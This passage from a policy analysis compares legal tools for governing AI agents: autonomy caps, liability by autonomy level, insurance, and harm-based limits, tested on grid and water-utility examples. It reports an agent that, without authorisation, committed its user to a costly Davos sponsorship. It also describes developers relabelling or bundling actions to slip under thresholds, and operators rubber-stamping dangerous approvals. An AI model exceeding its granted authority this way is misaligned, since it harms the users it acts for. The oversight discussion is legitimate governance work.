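| Mandatory testing | Before deployment, developers show that the agent stays controllable and within its assigned level, even under attack | A score that predicts how the agent will behave | No validated score |
| Limits by domain | Sensitive industries get lower maximum levels | A score that means the same for every model, and the risk at each level in each industry | No |
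| Insurance | Premiums depend on the agent's level, its domain and its safety mechanisms | The score, and the losses that agents cause at each level | No |
| Absolute ceilings | Nobody may develop or deploy an agent above a set level | The level at which agents endanger society | No, and nobody could safely find it by trial and error |

All four tools depend on the same unproven probes. If rigidity, independence and persistence overlap as much as the traits in Yap's steering experiment did, separate legal limits on them would mostly restrict the same property.

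Mandatory testing is the easiest of the four to defend, because a regulator could test behaviour directly, for example by checking whether the agent stops when told to. Absolute ceilings are the hardest to defend. Boddy and Joseph cite the view that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies a strict precautionary limit, but this view doesn't help a regulator decide where to set it.

Insurance has played a similar role before, when car insurers pushed for airbags. But insurers care about expected losses, which can have little to do with an agent's level of agency. Suppose an independent agent has a 10% chance each year of a mistake that costs €100, and a closely supervised one has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that costs €50 million. Their expected annual losses are €10 and €50,000. Boddy and Joseph would partly account for this by charging more in sensitive domains, but premiums would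 then depend mostly on the domain rather than on agency.

Insurers may also be slow to offer such policies. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* quotes an interviewee, Lior, who sees "very slow movement" in the industry. Many existing policies don't mention AI, and Lior says insurers normally fix such gaps only after a big loss.

### Liability that follows control

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, would use five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It wouldn't ban or cap anything. The brief argues that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, and that it should therefore move to developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control.

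Britain has done something similar for automated cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car isn't criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. Under a 2018 act covering civil claims, an insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from the company responsible.

For agents, liability would stay largely with the user at levels 1 and 2 and mostly with the developers at level 5. The brief is less clear about the levels in between. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift at level 3, but the main text groups level 3 with the agents whose users are still in charge. Developers of level 5 agents might also face strict liability, which applies even if they took reasonable care. Interface expects this to encourage developers to add approval steps and other controls so that their agents fall into a lower level.

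Interface acknowledges a large gap in the comparison with cars. British regulators must authorise a self-driving car before anyone uses it on the road, but nobody does this for agents. Users therefore have to choose a suitable agent without official assurance that it is safe. If the law fully protected users at level 5, they might also deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Interface therefore argues that neither side should escape liability completely.

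A more basic problem is that the user often chooses the level of autonomy. If the water utility removes an approval step, its agent becomes more autonomous, and a simple version of the rule would shift some of the liability to a developer who may not know about the change. The utility is better placed to prevent harm because it knows how much water the town needs. It might also count as a developer itself, since Interface uses that word for everyone who shapes what the agent can do.

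Low autonomy doesn't necessarily protect a provider from liability. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which take no actions. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. The case concerned published statements, so the ruling may not apply to an agent that advises an engineer.

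In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would classify each stage of an interaction instead of the whole agent. In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to write to the organisers but not to agree to the sponsorship. Its level of autonomy was the same for both actions, so that level doesn't help a court find where it went wrong. Yao would look for that point in the log of the interaction. At a utility, a court could compare the log with the written specification.

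In the United States, the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That makes gaps in liability law more serious. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), a December analysis in the online journal Just Security, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), published earlier in the same journal, calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do.

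Interface's scheme would narrow the gap that Rossini identifies, but mainly at the higher levels of autonomy. If a defective model gave bad advice through a level 2 agent, most of the liability would still fall on the user. Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* found no case directly about agentic AI.

### Three test cases

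Particular agents make the differences between these proposals easier to see:

- A *monitoring agent* reads a power grid's sensors every minute, all year, and sends staff a daily report. It can't do anything else.
- A *switching agent* can open a breaker that supplies 40,000 homes, but an operator must approve each command.
- A *chain* consists of a forecasting agent, a scheduling agent and a switching agent from three companies. Each may take up to ten actions in a row. They take eight each, and no person is involved. The first underestimates the evening's demand, the second schedules maintenance for that evening, and the third disconnects a line that the town needs.

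The first two resemble real uses. Anthropic had its model Claude rate groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated health checks of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Calls that moved sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the calls may have been simulations, but they show that a highly autonomous use can carry little risk and a less autonomous one can carry more.

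The table applies each proposal to the three cases, along with the alternative of limiting the harm an agent can do.

| Proposal | Monitoring agent | Switching agent | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on consecutive actions | May stop it for no benefit | Allows it | Works only if someone counts all 24 actions together |
| Limit on measured agency | Probably restricts it | Allows it | Misses it if each agent scores low |
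| Liability by autonomy level | Level unclear | Falls mostly on the user | Doesn't say how the developers share it |
| Limit on consequences | Allows it | Blocks large cuts | Works if the limit covers the combined effect |

Under a cap of 100 actions, the monitoring agent would have to stop after an hour and 40 minutes. Osogami could avoid this by counting only actions with a real effect on the outside world. But the paper's examples of such actions include calls to other software and interactions with people, so the daily report might still count. The agent would then need a person's attention after 100 days. Interface's levels combine several things, so the agent's level is ambiguous. It decides when to act, which suggests a high level, but its task is narrow, which suggests a low one.

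The three autonomy-based proposals fail more seriously with the switching agent. They all treat it as one of the safer agents because its longest sequence is a single action, it has little independence, and a person is in charge. But one bad approval could black out 40,000 homes, and people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Osogami would exclude an action that is dangerous in itself, but opening a breaker is routine when another line can carry the load.

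Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that US law already requires someone who delegates work to supervise it with reasonable care, and that how much care is reasonable depends on the possible harm. An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. By the same reasoning, the switching agent needs more supervision than the monitoring agent, even though it does far less by itself.

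Osogami would combine the actions of the agents in the chain into a graph and limit its size. The graph has 24 actions, so a limit of ten would stop the chain before the line was disconnected. Enforcing the limit requires a central controller or agents that report their actions to one another. Osogami says there is currently no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

Liability is also hard to assign when a system combines agents from several companies. Srinivasan (2026) points out in a blog post that nobody may have chosen the combination, because one agent can select the next while it runs. California's AB 316 stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't specify which of the companies should pay. Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff between agents, a verifiable identity that links each agent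 to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability.

One such rule would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Gabison and Xian object that if only that developer pays, the others have no incentive to improve their agents. When courts can't separate the causes, they often hold each party liable for the full harm, so the victim can recover all the damages from any one of them. That protects the victim, but a company with a sound agent might have to pay for another company's mistake.

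### Avoiding a threshold by relabelling

Companies could also lower an agent's official autonomy without making it safer. Under a cap on actions, the water agent's developer could replace separate speed changes with a tool that carries out a whole night's schedule, so that twenty-four changes count as one action. Osogami lets developers define the permitted actions and how to count them, and expects that they will therefore list everything the agent may do. The regulator would see these definitions but would have to notice the bundling in every application.

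If liability depended on an agent's level of autonomy, the easiest way for a developer to reduce its liability might be to add an approval button. The button could move the agent from level 5 to level 3 and shift liability to the user, even if the user approves everything. Feng and colleagues saw this weakness in their own scale.

The SmarterArticles blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea that when an automated system fails, a nearby person can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. For example, an operator could be blamed for approving a switching command even if they had no way to inspect the forecast behind it.

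A company could also evade limits on consequences by splitting one large disconnection into ten small ones, or by understating the harm its agent could do. But the grid operator can count the homes without power, and the total is the same whether the agent sent one command or ten.

### Limiting the consequences instead

A rule for the switching agent could forbid any command that would leave more than 500 homes without power, whoever approved it. The same rule would stop the chain, because the software that controls the breaker can check the final command regardless of how many agents contributed to it. But the limit has to cover the agents' combined effect. If 40 agents may each disconnect up to 5 megawatts of demand, together they could disconnect 200 megawatts without any of them exceeding its own limit.

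Osogami objects that nobody can list all the consequences that matter in an open-ended environment. The objection is strong for agents with broad access to the internet or a command line, and a cap on their unsupervised actions may be a sensible precaution. It is much weaker for agents that control pumps and breakers, because engineers already know which pressures, levels and loads are dangerous.

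Autonomy still matters for this equipment because a mistake does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. But a regulator could work out the permitted autonomy from the possible harm:

longest time without a check = safety margin / fastest rate at which the agent can use it up

The water utility's agent can lower the tank by at most 5 percentage points an hour, so a tank at 70% would take at least four hours to fall to its 50% fire reserve. If the utility needs two of those hours to reverse the fall, someone or something must check the level at least every two hours.

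The monitoring agent doesn't use up any margin, so this rule sets no limit on how long it may run. The switching agent can use up the whole margin with one command, so the check has to come before the command takes effect. For a chain, the utility would use the combined rate. The rule works only if the check would catch the problem. For a tank level, the check can be ordinary software.

### Should the law require approval of every action?

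Anthropic argues that it is too early for the law to prescribe how people supervise agents. It says a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It notes that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to interrupting them. Claude Code also stops by itself, and asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic wants the law to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

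Anthropic has a commercial interest in opposing a rule that a person must approve every action, since it sells agents and they are less useful to customers if they keep stopping for approval. Its argument against the rule is still fairly strong, because people tend to approve dangerous commands after dozens of prompts. The rule would also require someone to approve the monitoring agent's 1,440 sensor readings a day.

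The evidence doesn't support dropping approval requirements for high-stakes actions. Anthropic says that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. By contrast, cutting power takes effect at once, so users may have no chance to interrupt it. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and more interruptions don't prove that users catch the mistakes that matter.

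Anthropic's alternative would be harder to enforce. An inspector can check a log for approvals, but can't tell from it whether an operator could have intervened. Operators would need to show that they can, for instance by running drills like the fake requests suggested for the water utility. A law could require such drills, and require approval only for actions that take effect immediately and are hard to undo.
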